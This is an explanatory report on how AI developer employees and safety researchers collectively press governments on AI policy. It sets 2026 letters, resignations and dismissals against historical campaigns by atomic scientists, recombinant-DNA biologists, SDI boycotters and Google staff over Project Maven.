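# How AI developer staff and safety researchers gain collective influence over governments

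## Who are these groups, and what counts as influence over a government?

Employees of the companies that build the most capable AI systems and researchers who study how such systems could cause serious harm have begun to act together to change what governments do about AI. They sign open letters, testify before legislatures, file arguments in court, refuse certain kinds of work, and press their employers to change their positions on bills and government contracts. Many of the cases date from 2026, and most are American.

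People close to these events disagree about how much these groups achieve. In an October article for the news site Axios, *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion*, Curi (2026) reported that a "small cadre of elite AI researchers" was challenging executives, shaping policy and complicating the companies' negotiations with Washington. Some of these researchers, she wrote, had become nearly as influential in setting the terms of the debate as Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, the chief executives of OpenAI and Anthropic. These claims cover several kinds of influence, and a researcher may have one without the others. A researcher may change an employer's mind without changing anything in Washington, or be prominent in the public debate without doing either.

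### The groups and their interests

The largest group is the current staff of frontier AI companies, the firms that train the most capable general models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. In July 2026 about a thousand of them, from rival firms, signed a letter asking the US government for regulation, as Washenko (2026) reported in *AI company employees petition US government for regulation*. Current staff see things that outsiders do not, but the firm they want the state to restrain pays them, often partly in shares, and can dismiss them. They also disagree among themselves. According to HuffPost Greece's *OpenAI και Anthropic*, which relays an Axios report with more than twenty sources, some employees of the two companies think that safeguards can contain the risks, while others doubt it and even propose suspending the training of stronger models. Because the July letter had to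 be acceptable to about a thousand people, it probably asks for less than the most worried of them want.

Former staff no longer take instructions from a manager, but some still have interests at stake. Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic engineer, resigned in September 2026 with a post on X calling for a pause in development (Associated Press, *Anthropic and OpenAI sound alarm on AI safety*, 2026). He has pledged to donate his Anthropic equity (Zvi, *AI #195*), but others may keep theirs. Three safety researchers whom OpenAI dismissed at the start of October have a different stake, because they dispute the grounds for their dismissal. They warned that the firings may have a "chilling" effect on employees (Dent, *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*, 2026). Former staff also worry about different dangers. Sarah Shoker, who once led OpenAI's geopolitics team, told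 the Associated Press that talk of existential risk (the risk that AI destroys humanity or its future) draws attention away from existing harms, such as killing with AI-assisted weapons.

Other safety researchers work outside the companies, including independent evaluators, who test models for dangerous abilities. Evaluators need access, which only the companies can grant, and freedom to publish, without which their findings carry little weight. These needs conflict. In *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, citing two people familiar with the October 2026 talks. Anthropic said this did not accurately describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI said it was not seeking approval rights over the full text of reports.

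Researchers in government institutes depend on politicians instead. They are closer to the people in power than petition signers are, but less free to criticise them. The American testing centre, a small division of the Commerce Department known as CAISSI, has no permanent head and a budget of $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the centre's officials were recently asked to report informally to a White House office (*Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety*, 2026).

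### What joint action is not

Joint action here means that several of these people act together, in their own names, on a question of public policy. In corporate lobbying, management chooses the position and the company pays for the campaign. In May 2025 Anthropic was lobbying members of Congress against a federal bill that would have stopped states from regulating AI (known in law as pre-emption), as Albergotti (2025) reported in *Anthropic emerges as an adversary to Trump's big bill*. Many safety researchers may have agreed with Anthropic, but the company did the lobbying, and a company can change its position. Wiblin's *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies*, an essay in favour of more pressure on these firms, accuses Anthropic of later circulating a draft federal bill that would itself bar states from requiring published safety plans, independent evaluations or incident reports.

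The two kinds of action can still reinforce each other. The Associated Press found that the companies used Coxon's post to highlight their own safety efforts, just when they needed new capital before going public. So a staff protest may unintentionally serve an employer's purposes.

Staff who petition for safety rules want something only the state can grant, and they claim to want it for everybody. A trade union that bargains over pay, by contrast, wants something the employer can grant and its members will enjoy. A whistleblower is a current or former worker who reports wrongdoing or danger to a regulator, a lawmaker or the public. One person with one document may be enough, because a whistleblower's influence comes from the facts disclosed. The influence of a mass letter, which may disclose nothing new, comes from who signed it and how many did.

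Real cases can fit more than one of these categories. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'* that OpenAI accused the three researchers of mishandling sensitive information, that they replied with a joint open letter, and that twenty House Democrats then wrote to Altman asking him to protect whistleblowers. The episode involved an individual grievance, a collective appeal, and possibly a disclosure.

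### Voice and exit

In his 1970 book *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty*, the economist Albert Hirschman gave the standard account of what people can do when they are dissatisfied with an organisation. They can leave, which he called exit, or stay and try to improve it by speaking up, which he called voice. Hirschman (2008) noted in a later dictionary entry, *Exit and voice*, that the two are not mutually exclusive.

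Whether people choose exit or voice depends on what they would have to give up for each. Voice takes time, effort and sometimes money. Hirschman at first assumed that exit generally required no sacrifice unless loyalty held a person back. That assumption fits a shopper better than an engineer who would lose unvested shares by resigning. He also thought that the more discontent people release through exit, the less remains to drive voice. On that view, if an AI company's most alarmed employees all resign, fewer people inside will raise objections, and the company may become less careful.

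The possibility of exit can also strengthen voice. Wiblin argues that objections from staff at AI companies work partly because managers fear that employees will come to see them as the bad guys, which would make it harder to hire and keep talent. Managers fear this more when employees have more bargaining power. Critics of Hirschman objected, with some justification, that "loyalty" could explain almost any outcome after the fact. His scheme is more useful for naming people's options than for predicting which one they will take.

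Coxon combined both responses when he resigned and used his departure to criticise Anthropic's safety practices in public. Curi reported that several colleagues who stayed then endorsed his concerns. According to the boiler picture, dissent inside the company should have fallen after he left, but it rose, at least in the short run.

### Epistemic communities

Hirschman wrote about pressure on the organisation itself. Why a government should listen to a group of experts is a separate problem, and the political scientist Peter Haas proposed an answer to it. Haas (1992), in *Introduction*, the opening article of a journal issue on how states coordinate policy, defined an epistemic community as a network of professionals with recognised expertise in a field and an authoritative claim to knowledge that policy requires. Its members have four things in common:

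- values that give them a reason to act
- beliefs about what causes the problem, and so about which policies would help
- standards for judging what counts as knowledge in their field
- a shared policy project

Officials turn to such networks when they are uncertain, sometimes about what their own interests are. Often a crisis or shock must first disrupt the officials' habits. The networks' influence lasts if their members then take up posts in ministries, regulators and advisory bodies.

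In the same journal issue, Adler (1992) gave the example of American experts on nuclear arms control, whose ideas the US government took as the basis for negotiating with the Soviet Union. Those ideas later formed the starting point for the agreements limiting anti-ballistic missiles, which are meant to shoot down incoming warheads. Adler also suggested that these experts were several factions with common ground against shared rivals, so the quarrels inside AI companies do not by themselves disqualify safety researchers from being an epistemic community. Many safety researchers are engineers in private employment, but that does not disqualify them either, since Cross (2013), in *Re-thinking Epistemic Communities Twenty Years Later*, criticised earlier research for looking too narrowly at groups of scientists.

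Money is a harder problem for classifying these groups as epistemic communities. Haas saw collaboration on a common policy agenda among people with no shared material interest as a strong sign of an epistemic community. Engineers at competing companies who sign the same letter come close to this. But many of them own shares in the industry, and regulation might lower the value of those shares, or raise it by burdening smaller rivals. Haas also distinguished epistemic communities from interest groups by arguing that members of an epistemic community would withdraw from the policy debate if evidence undermined their beliefs about causes, while an interest group would carry on. Nobody can apply that criterion to AI safety researchers until such evidence appears.

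Haas's article also gives reasons for modest expectations. Earlier studies had found that scientists had only a slight and passing influence on American policy. One contributor to the issue, John Ikenberry, concluded from the economic settlement after the Second World War that experts could agree only in areas removed from everyday politics. AI safety is hardly removed from politics. President Trump has dismissed talk of risks to humanity as a "hoax", the Associated Press reported. Haas was also studying experts' political effect, which doesn't show whether their advice was correct.

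### Routes and degrees of influence

Staff and researchers can influence a government directly, through letters, testimony, court briefs, political donations or a period of public service. The July 2026 petition is an example. They can also influence it indirectly by changing their employer's position, which then changes what the government does. Some OpenAI employees claim to have influenced their company's attitude to regulation in this way.

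The indirect route requires staff to change their company's position and that new position to change a law. An observer who is 60 per cent confident that the first step happened, and 60 per cent confident that the second followed if it did, should be only 36 per cent confident that staff changed the law by this route. Success at the first step can also make the second less likely. A source close to the Trump administration told Curi that researchers had "neutered" OpenAI as a force in policy, although a White House official called the company an incredible partner. If the first source is right, staff who win the argument inside their company may leave it with less influence in Washington.

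Claims of influence also vary in strength. The weakest is that a group got officials to discuss an issue they would otherwise have ignored. The letter from the twenty House Democrats is an example. They asked Altman to keep OpenAI's pause on its models until independent oversight exists, but twenty of the House's 435 members cannot force him to do so.

A group gains access when officials invite its members to a meeting, a hearing or an advisory body, or ask for comments on a draft. Access has risks, since officials can also influence the group. Critics of the new reporting arrangement at CAISSI told the Associated Press that its findings could be altered or muted in deference to the industry, while others thought that closeness to the president might bring the centre prominence and funds.

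A change in a stated position is stronger evidence if the position is the government's. When a company announces that it now supports a bill, staff may have influenced the company, but no public authority has acted yet. The White House said in November 2026 that Trump had commissioned a report on AI risks from his science advisers. This is notable because he had spoken of a hoax, but commissioning a report mainly puts a subject on the agenda and does not commit him to a new view.

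The most demanding claim is that the group changed a binding decision, such as a statute, regulation, court order or signed contract. Blocking a measure that officials would otherwise have adopted also counts.

These degrees run from weaker to stronger claims, but not always from less to more important ones. Haas quoted the political scientist E. E. Schattschneider's remark that defining the alternatives is "the supreme instrument of power". Experts who persuade officials that only three options are workable have shaped the outcome before anyone votes, and may leave little trace.

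### Three tests for a claim of influence

Haas called the method for showing that experts had influence straightforward but painstaking. Researchers trace what the experts did and when, look for effects on decision-makers, and explore other explanations. His advice yields three tests that apply to letters, resignations and lobbying.

The first test of influence is whether the pressure began before officials made up their minds, because later pressure cannot have caused the decision. Officials may decide months before they announce anything.

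Evidence that the decision-maker responded comes next. Good evidence includes internal memos, a bill that adopts a distinctive phrase from a petition, and testimony from an official with no reason to flatter the petitioners. Public thanks are weaker evidence because, as Haas pointed out, politicians sometimes consult experts to justify a policy they already wanted, and can shift some of the blame to those experts if it fails.

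The last test is whether other causes would have produced the same result anyway. Curi herself noted some possible ones. Political backlash against AI had grown, safety incidents had drawn more scrutiny, and executives who saw some regulation as inevitable were trying to make it as favourable as possible. This test can be too strict. If a petition and a scandal would each have been enough to bring about a law, neither was necessary, and an observer who applied the test mechanically would conclude that neither caused it. A scandal may also have made officials willing to listen to experts, as Haas's theory predicts. The useful comparison is between places that suffered the same shock, some with an active group of experts and some without.

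A campaign can precede a law without producing it. In an invented example, an AI agent disables hospital booking systems for two days in January, and by 10 February the ministry has drafted a law that would make companies report dangerous incidents. On 3 March, 400 AI engineers publish a letter asking for such a law. Parliament passes it on 20 May, and the minister praises the engineers in her speech. Their campaign almost certainly did not produce the law, because the draft was complete before the letter appeared, the government had a comfortable majority, and a neighbouring country that suffered the same failure passed the same law without a letter from anyone.

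In a version of this example with one detail changed, the February draft gave companies thirty days to report an incident. The engineers asked for three days and parliament agreed, while the neighbouring country kept thirty. The engineers would then have a fair claim to credit for the deadline, though still not for the law as a whole.

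## What did earlier movements of scientists and engineers achieve?

American scientists and engineers have organised to change government policy several times. Nuclear physicists lobbied over the atomic bomb in 1945, molecular biologists over gene splicing in the 1970s, and physicists over missile defence in the 1980s. In 2018, Google employees put pressure on their own company. These groups had some success in changing how the state governed research, but much less in persuading a government to give up a weapon it wanted. One physicist who opposed such a weapon lost his security clearance.

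### The atomic scientists, 1945 and 1946

The Manhattan Project was the wartime American programme to build an atomic bomb. Many of its scientists had joined because they feared that Germany would build one first, but by the spring of 1945 Germany was beaten. A committee of seven at the project's Metallurgical Laboratory in Chicago, led by the Nobel laureate James Franck, then sent a report to the War Department. *The Franck Report* (Franck, Hughes and colleagues, 1945) proposed that the United States demonstrate the bomb in a desert or on a barren island, in front of representatives of the other Allied nations, instead of dropping it on Japan without warning.

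The 1945 Franck Report dealt mostly with the years after the war. It argued that foreign physicists already knew the basic science, so secrecy would protect the American lead in nuclear weapons for a few years at most. It also argued that only an international agreement could prevent an arms race, and that a surprise nuclear attack on Japan would destroy the trust such an agreement needed.

Leo Szilard, a committee member whose early ideas had helped start the project, also tried to reach the president. He took a memorandum to James Byrnes, soon to be secretary of state, who refused to show it to President Truman, according to the Nuclear Museum. In July Szilard started a petition. Fifty-nine colleagues signed an early draft, *Leo Szilard's Petition to the President*, which asked Truman to rule out using atomic bombs at that stage of the war. Szilard softened the wording to attract more signers,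 and seventy people, including him, signed the final version of 17 July. That version, *A Petition to the President of the United States* (1945), asked Truman not to use the bomb unless the United States had published its surrender terms in detail and Japan had refused them. The signers ranged from research assistants and junior chemists to Eugene Wigner, one of the leading theoretical physicists of the day.

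These demands were milder than their reputation. *Manhattan Project Scientists and the Use of the Atomic Bomb* (Kirstein, 2001) counts 171 scientists and support staff behind that summer's petitions, reports and letters, and argues that they wanted to influence how the United States used the bomb, not whether it did. Franck's committee accepted that the bomb might be used on Japan after a demonstration, if the United Nations and the American public approved. But the documents passed through officials who disagreed with them. Arthur Compton, the director of the Chicago laboratory, favoured prompt use and wrongly told Washington that Franck's committee wanted to outlaw any use of the bomb in war. An adviser to the secretary of war repeated the mistake. At Los Alamos, where the army assembled the bombs, the director, J. Robert Oppenheimer, kept the petition from circulating because he thought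 scientists should not try to influence such decisions. Two chemists in Tennessee wrote a counter-petition accusing Szilard of endangering the project's security.

General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, insisted that the petition go through official channels. Neither Truman nor the secretary of war saw it before the bombing of Hiroshima on 6 August, according to the Nuclear Museum's page on the *Szilard Petition*. Dannen's *Groves Seeks Evidence against Szilard* shows that Groves was looking for evidence to use against Szilard while the petition was still circulating. Officials later drew up lists that sorted the signers into "important" and "not important" and noted when many of them had left the project. Dannen infers that the lists were used to punish signers. Kirstein found no evidence of a purge but did find continuing surveillance.

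The petitioners had very little leverage. They could not appeal to the public without breaking secrecy law. The army had tested its first bomb the day before the date on their final petition, so it could finish the work without their goodwill. Officials also thought scientists already had a voice through a panel of senior physicists advising the War Department.

Within five months, many of the same people had helped defeat the May-Johnson bill, which reached Congress on 3 October 1945 with Truman's support. The bill would have put atomic energy under a powerful commission and allowed military officers to hold its top posts in some circumstances. It also threatened scientists with prison for sharing information. Andrew May, the House committee's chairman, allowed one day of hearings, and scientists who had put up with army control during the war were furious. Scientists at the four main project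 sites agreed to send representatives to Washington to meet senators three times a week (Garisto 2021, *December 1945*).

The campaigners had a small office, one secretary and a new organisation, the Federation of Atomic Scientists, which grew to nearly 2,500 members by 1948, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Our History*. In Chicago they recruited a law professor, Edward Levi, to criticise the bill. They also had allies who represented far more voters, including the League of Women Voters, the Farm Bureau and the Congress of Industrial Organizations, a federation of trade unions, according to the National WWII Museum's *The Atomic Energy Act of 1946*. May gave way and held a second day of hearings, at which Szilard testified. One of Truman's aides, John Snyder, then explained the bill's faults to Truman, who dropped it before the end of November. A Senate committee spent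 much of that autumn learning physics from scientists. In December its chairman, Brien McMahon, introduced a rival bill that gave control to civilians, and Truman signed a revised version as the Atomic Energy Act on 1 August 1946.

This campaign succeeded where the petition had failed mainly because the setting had changed. In July a handful of men decided in secret, and any one of several superiors could stop a document. In October the decision lay with Congress, where a bill has to survive hearings, amendments and two chambers, and the scientists needed to hold it up at only one of these stages. Hiroshima had also made the bomb public, so the scientists could talk to newspapers, and legislators who knew no physics needed someone to explain it. Fame cannot explain the campaign's success. According to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*, Oppenheimer, Enrico Fermi and Ernest Lawrence,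 three of the best-known physicists in the country, all regarded the May-Johnson bill as acceptable, and much of the opposition came from less prominent staff in Chicago and Oak Ridge.

The autumn request was also easier to grant. The petitioners wanted the president to replace one plan for controlling atomic energy with another, whereas in July they had asked him to hold back a weapon that he thought might end the war. Civilian control also had supporters with little interest in physics. Eugene Rabinowitch, who helped write the Franck Report, asked the army to declassify it in January 1946 as part of the campaign for the McMahon bill, according to the Nuclear Secrecy Blog. An officer suspected that the aim was to show that scientists had foreseen the political problems early.

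The scientists can claim a good deal of credit for the defeat of the May-Johnson bill, since Truman supported it before they began to lobby and abandoned it afterwards, on advice that echoed their complaints. They can claim less credit for the final law, because the Senate added a committee through which the army and navy could press their views, and the president kept the power to hand weapons to the armed forces. Wendell Furry, a Harvard physicist who had just been lobbying in Washington, told The Harvard Crimson (*Furry Fears Military Control in Atomic Bill*) that the bill was "terrible but not as bad as it might have been".

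The atomic scientists lost most on secrecy. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 created a legal category, restricted data, for all information about making atomic weapons that the government had not released. *A tale of openness and secrecy* (Wellerstein, 2012) explains that people at the time often read this as covering even designs that private citizens had worked out for themselves, and that the penalties for mishandling restricted data included death.

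Civilian control lasted, and the Atomic Energy Commission existed until 1975. International control, which the scientists had wanted most, never came. Smithsonian Magazine (2023) partly blames the scientists, because their publicity campaign never got beyond radio for lack of money and did not tell listeners what to do. Better publicity might have helped at home, but it seems unlikely to have settled the dispute between Washington and Moscow.

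### The Oppenheimer hearing, 1954

Oppenheimer tried to influence the government more quietly than Szilard, by advising it from within. After the war, he used that position to argue against developing the hydrogen bomb, which would be far more destructive than the atomic bomb. His influence depended on access to officials and secrets, which required a security clearance that the government could revoke. He lost the argument, and the United States tested a hydrogen device in 1952.

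Two years later the Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian body his colleagues had campaigned for, revoked Oppenheimer's security clearance after a four-week closed hearing. His accusers said he had communist sympathies. The Commission found "fundamental defects" in his character. It did not question his loyalty or allege that he had leaked or mishandled secrets, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Robert Oppenheimer was wrongly stripped of security clearance, U.S. says* (2022).

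The Atomic Energy Commission may have revoked J. Robert Oppenheimer's security clearance in 1954 to punish him for his advice. Jennifer Granholm, the energy secretary who annulled the decision in December 2022, suggested that his opposition to the hydrogen bomb had led to it, as Whitcomb (2022) reported for Reuters. She also said that the Commission had broken its own rules, in the Department of Energy's *Secretary Granholm Statement on DOE Order Vacating 1954 Atomic Energy Commission Decision* (2022). Wellerstein (2022), in *Oppenheimer*, described the result as "Vacated but not Vindicated", which is fair, because cancelling an unfair procedure does not settle what a fair one would have decided. The annulment came too late to benefit Oppenheimer, who died in 1967. Since 1954, others who advised the government on weapons had been able to see that they might lose their clearance if they dissented.

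### Recombinant DNA, 1974 to 1977

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms, a technique called recombinant DNA. Some of them worried that an altered bacterium might escape from a laboratory and spread disease. In 1974 a committee of prominent researchers led by the biochemist Paul Berg asked colleagues worldwide to suspend the experiments that looked most dangerous, which were those with animal tumour viruses and those that made bacteria more toxic or more resistant to drugs. The committee published its appeal in *Science* and *Nature*, the two journals that most biologists read.

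According to Time's *Doomsday*, 134 scientists, a few lawyers and 18 reporters attended the meeting that followed in February 1975, at Asilomar on the Californian coast. The participants agreed that most of the work could resume, with stricter safety precautions for riskier experiments. In June 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the government's main funder of biomedical research, issued rules that incorporated many of Asilomar's principles. The NIH relaxed them over the following years as the feared dangers failed to appear, according to Xconomy's *Amid Gene Editing Worry, A Return To Biotech’s 1st “Asilomar Moment”* (2015).

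The biologists had strong leverage because the state could hardly regulate the new technique without them. Only they could do the experiments, and almost no one else could judge the risks. They also did not have to persuade a hostile government, since the NIH had no rules of its own to defend and wanted the research to continue.

Critics have complained ever since Asilomar that the scientists chose which questions to ask as well as how to answer them. The organisers limited the discussion to laboratory hazards and left out biological weapons and the genetic alteration of humans. A critique published by the Center for Genetics and Society holds that Asilomar's real legacy was a model in which scientists govern themselves, and that this model may win the public's acquiescence. Financial interests strengthen the complaint. Stanford University applied for a patent on the basic technique in November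 1974, during the moratorium, and Berg, who worked there, knew of the plan. People who stood to gain from the research had a large part in deciding its limits, though this doesn't prove that the safety rules were too weak.

Harvard planned a special laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, for the riskier recombinant DNA experiments. On 23 June 1976, the day the NIH published its rules for this research, residents crowded into City Hall for a public hearing. The mayor, Alfred Vellucci, wanted a ban. In July the city council voted 5–4 for a three-month moratorium on the more dangerous categories of experiment, as the activist magazine Science for the People reported in *Current Opinion*. The council later extended the moratorium by three months.

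The council also asked for a board to study the matter. Some people wanted it to include supporters and opponents of the research, but the Cambridge City Manager (1976) rejected this in a letter to the council. He chose ordinary residents, including a physician, a clerk at a typewriter-ribbon company and a nun who worked as a nurse. According to Cambridge Day, none had experience in biological research. They met twice a week for four months and heard both sides, much as a jury would.

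In December 1976 the board recommended that the research continue under the NIH rules with some local additions. Laboratories would have to write safety manuals, train all their staff and submit the manuals to a city biohazards committee. The council made these recommendations law in February 1977. Mayor Vellucci's proposed ban failed, as Dalton reported in *City Council Approves DNA Research*, and The Harvard Crimson recorded that even he supported the ordinance in the final vote.

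The biologists kept their research, and lay people with no initial stake in it had examined their case and largely accepted it. The city's law was still in force in 1980, when the council revived the board to consider commercial manufacturing (McKibben, 1980, *City Committee Will Study Manufacture Using DNA*). Members of Congress introduced sixteen bills on the subject over a few years, but none became law.

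### The boycott of Star Wars, 1985 to 1987

The Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), which critics called Star Wars, was President Reagan's programme to develop a shield against nuclear missiles. The administration proposed to spend $26 billion on research and development over five years, according to Physics Today's *Star Wars and the debate among physicists*. In the spring of 1985 the SDI office began to recruit university scientists. It received about three thousand inquiries and advertised the academic response as "immediate and overwhelming".

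Physicists at Cornell and the University of Illinois responded to the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI) with a pledge neither to seek nor to accept its money. The pledge, which the American Physical Society has republished, called the programme "ill conceived and dangerous". It also argued that each researcher who took part would lend a university's name to SDI, and that the administration wanted respected names to win votes in Congress. The organisers were therefore trying to withhold credibility at least as much as labour.

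Physics Today reported that by May 1986, 3,700 faculty members and 2,800 graduate students had signed the pledge against the "Star Wars" program, including majorities in 59 physics departments. At the top twenty departments, 57 per cent of the faculty had signed, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Scientists' 'Star Wars' Protests Not Likely to Cripple Program*. Kogut, one of the organisers, later claimed nearly 7,000 signers at more than 110 departments in *Say No to a 'Dumb, Dangerous' Program*. Hundreds of British scientists made a similar pledge.

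The pledge showed widespread opposition to SDI among academic physicists, but it was weak as a boycott. Many signers may never have wanted SDI money, and with three thousand inquiries, the office probably had plenty of people to choose from. Weapons laboratories and defence companies could do most of the work anyway. The organisers hoped to slow funding in Congress, but it is hard to connect the pledge to any particular vote. The programme continued until 1993, when the Clinton administration renamed it and gave it more modest aims.

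The pledge also divided scientists. A rival group of around 90, led by the physicist Frederick Seitz, told a Senate subcommittee that it was unscientific to oppose SDI so early. Ruina, in *SDI Boycott Violates Academic Freedom*, shared the signers' worries about the programme but urged extreme caution about pressuring colleagues. A harder problem, raised in the American Physical Society discussion *Interface with the Public*, is that a reader could take seven thousand signatures either as a professional judgement that the shield would not work or as the politics of people who happened to be physicists. The society itself published a technical study of beam weapons, which an official could not reject without saying what was wrong with the physics. Gwynne, in *Physicists Question SDI Weapons*, reported that the study cast doubt on several of the programme's basic assumptions.

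### Project Maven, 2018

Unlike most university physicists, Google's employees could influence the Pentagon through their employer, which was one of its suppliers. Google had a contract to help with Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone video. In the spring of 2018, staff wrote to the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, that "Google should not be in the business of war", and asked him to cancel the contract and promise that the company would never build warfare technology.

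Nearly 4,000 Google employees signed a petition against Project Maven, the company's Pentagon contract for analyzing drone footage, and about a dozen resigned, according to Gizmodo (2018). Gizmodo called these the first known mass resignations at Google over a business decision. More than a thousand AI researchers, many of them outside the company, signed a letter supporting the protesters, according to the Software Ethics Casebook. The protesters' strength came mainly from Google's need to hire and keep people like these.

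Google's management resisted at first, then partly gave way. Digital Trends reported that Google had decided to complete the work it had already promised but not to renew the contract. In June, Pichai published principles under which Google would not develop AI for weapons or for other technologies whose main purpose was to injure people. This was less than the staff had asked for, since he added that Google would keep working with the military in other areas.

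The Pentagon continued Maven with other companies, including Palantir, a data-analysis firm that won a Maven contract worth up to $480 million in 2024. The protest changed the government's suppliers and perhaps caused a short delay, but it did not change what the government did.

Even the change at Google was temporary. In February 2025, the company removed the weapons pledge from its principles, less than seven years after publishing it. Its executives argued that democracies should lead in AI and companies should work with governments to support national security. No law required the pledge, so Google could drop it without permission. Employees objected again when Google signed a new Pentagon contract in 2026, but Nolan (2026) judged in *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* that their leverage now appeared limited.

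### What the successes had in common

| Case | Demand | Who took part | Leverage | Official response | How long the result lasted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Franck Report and Szilard petition, 1945 | Demonstrate the bomb, or publish surrender terms before using it | Committee of 7; 70 signers, some eminent | Very little, because of secrecy | Superiors held the petition back | No result |
| May-Johnson campaign, 1945–46 | Civilian control, less secrecy | Staff at four main project sites | Expertise, public prestige, civic allies | Truman dropped the bill; Congress passed another | Commission lasted until 1975; strict secrecy remained |
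| Oppenheimer, until 1954 | No hydrogen bomb | One very prominent adviser | Access to officials | Revoked his clearance | Decision stood until 2022 |
| Recombinant DNA, 1974–77 | Pause, then safety rules | 134 scientists at Asilomar | Control of the experiments | NIH rules; Cambridge ordinance | NIH rules relaxed over the years; ordinance still in force in 1980 |
| SDI pledge, 1985–87 | No support for SDI | Nearly 7,000 academics | Universities' good name | Programme continued | No clear result |
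| Project Maven, 2018 | Leave Maven, never build weapons | Nearly 4,000 staff, about a dozen resignations | Google's need for talent | Pentagon used other suppliers | Google's pledge lasted until 2025 |

The successful campaigns had two things in common, though half a dozen campaigns are too few to prove what makes one succeed. First, the atomic scientists in Congress, the biologists at Asilomar and, within their own company, Google's staff all faced a decision-maker who could still change course without giving up too much. Second, each group offered expertise that the decision-maker could not quickly get elsewhere. Senators needed people who could explain the bomb, the NIH needed biologists to write rules for biology, and Google needed its engineers. By contrast, the army already had its bomb in July 1945, and the Pentagon could replace Google.

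Offering a practical alternative, such as the McMahon bill or the draft safety rules, helped these movements, though Franck's committee had also offered one without success. The results that lasted longest were those that a public body had turned into law.

The scientists who succeeded also wanted things that suited their own profession. Atomic scientists opposed the May-Johnson bill, which threatened their freedom to do research, and biologists backed the Asilomar rules, which allowed research to resume. These successes are therefore less encouraging for AI staff who want governments to slow their own field. The closest precedent for that is the biologists' moratorium of 1974, which was voluntary, covered only some experiments and lasted less than a year.

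Scientists have sometimes helped to restrain weapons. Bridger's *Scientists and the Ethics of Cold War Weapons Research* describes how elite physicists used their influence as advisers to press for arms control, an effort that culminated in the Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963. The Arms Control Association's *Physicists Built the Bomb, Urged Restraint Too* credits American and Soviet physicists, sometimes working together, with helping to limit nuclear tests and missile defences. But the American physicists had years to make their case, and Soviet colleagues who could make it to their own government.

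## Where does their leverage come from?

People who work on AI have leverage over companies and officials, much as gene-splicing biologists had over the government in the 1970s. Companies struggle to replace them, governments know less than they do about the newest models, and people tend to believe a warning when the speaker gives something up to make it. They are also harder to ignore or punish when many of them act at once.

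### Belfield's two explanations

*Activism by the AI Community* (Belfield, 2020) reviews six years of campaigns by AI researchers and technology workers and examines why some worked. In one, 4,500 researchers signed a letter about weapons that choose their own targets, a subject campaigners had already brought before a United Nations forum. In another, fifty researchers announced a boycott of KAIST, a South Korean university that had opened a centre with an arms company, and KAIST soon clarified that it would not work on such weapons. In November 2018, 20,000 Google workers stopped work for a day over sexual harassment, which helped end compulsory private arbitration for full-time staff.

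Belfield's first explanation was expertise. He treated AI researchers as an epistemic community, in Haas's sense, and drew on Cross's account of when such communities persuade officials. They are more likely to succeed when the problem is prominent but poorly understood, and when they have respected data and access to officials. It also helps if they act before politicians have taken fixed positions and are more united than their rivals. Belfield thought AI researchers met most of these conditions in 2020, but he expected their opportunity for influence to shrink as the subject became less new and more partisan.

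His second explanation was bargaining power, which depends on how much each side would lose if they failed to agree. He thought technology companies would lose a good deal because their products need constant maintenance, their staff are hard to replace, and companies that sell to the public fear bad publicity. Well-paid engineers can also afford to walk out. But few belonged to unions, and many had signed non-disclosure agreements that kept them quiet even after they left.

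Belfield was right that AI would become more political, but the window for influence has stayed open, perhaps because new models keep raising new problems, as he thought they might. State legislators introduced 1,346 bills on AI in 2026, according to Transformer's *How to fill Congress’s AI knowledge gap*. Belfield left open whether the supply of trained people would catch up with demand, and at the top of the market it has not. In May 2026, Google DeepMind employees in Britain also voted to unionise, a first for a frontier AI company according to Lovely's *AI Worker Power is Near Its Peak*.

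An appendix to the paper has held up less well, because employees can block only their own company, as Project Maven had already shown. Belfield described American military AI there as a three-player game in which the government, company managers and employees could each block a change by refusing to take part. But by May 2026, as Lovely noted, the Pentagon had agreements for classified work with Google, OpenAI, Microsoft and several others.

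### Scarce labour

When a leading researcher resigns, the company loses knowledge as well as labor. According to a report from the Chinese outlet 36Kr, carried in Wallstreetcn's *从实习生日薪5000，到上亿年薪，AI人才争夺陷入疯狂*, researchers learn by trial and error how large to make a model, how to mix its training data and which methods fail, and they write little of this down in a form that others could use. A rival that hires them gains this knowledge without paying for the failed experiments. Some candidates reveal their team's methods as early as the job interview. One full experiment on a large model can use computing worth tens of millions of yuan, or even more than a hundred million, so a single mistake may cost more than several researchers earn in a year.

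Estimates of how many such people exist depend on who is included. Belfield cited estimates of 22,400 to 300,000 for the whole AI workforce. For the most advanced systems, the number may be only a few hundred, according to tportal's *Ova industrija stvorila je tržište rada kakvo Silicijska dolina nije vidjela*, which relays a Euronews report. A headhunter told 36Kr that about 200 people in all of China could lead large-scale pre-training, the first and most expensive stage of building a model. Headhunters earn more when talent looks scarce, so these numbers are rough at best.

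Pay is better evidence, because companies would not spend so much on people they could easily replace. In 2018, a specialist with little experience could earn between $300,000 and $500,000 a year. By 2025, OpenAI's roughly 4,000 employees received shares worth an average of $1.5 million each, according to Wall Street Journal reporting cited in Antena 3's *Cât câștigă, în medie, un angajat OpenAI. Sumele sunt uluitoare*. That was about 34 times the average at comparable technology companies in the year before they went public. Curi reported packages in the hundreds of millions for a small elite.

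The best-known pay figures are also the most doubtful. In 2025 reports spread that Meta was offering signing bonuses of $100 million. Altman said publicly that Meta was making offers, and Ben Mann, an Anthropic co-founder, confirmed them and called them cheap for the value these people create. A Meta spokesman denied that anyone had received such a bonus and said the figure combined different kinds of pay. *AI 人才的天价年薪，定价权握在买方账本手里* (宁, 2026), an essay on the business site Huxiu, recounts this dispute and argues that a buyer sets the price by how much it would lose if a rival hired the person. The premium therefore goes to people who work on whatever is currently holding the industry back, and if that bottleneck moves, the same person becomes cheaper to hire.

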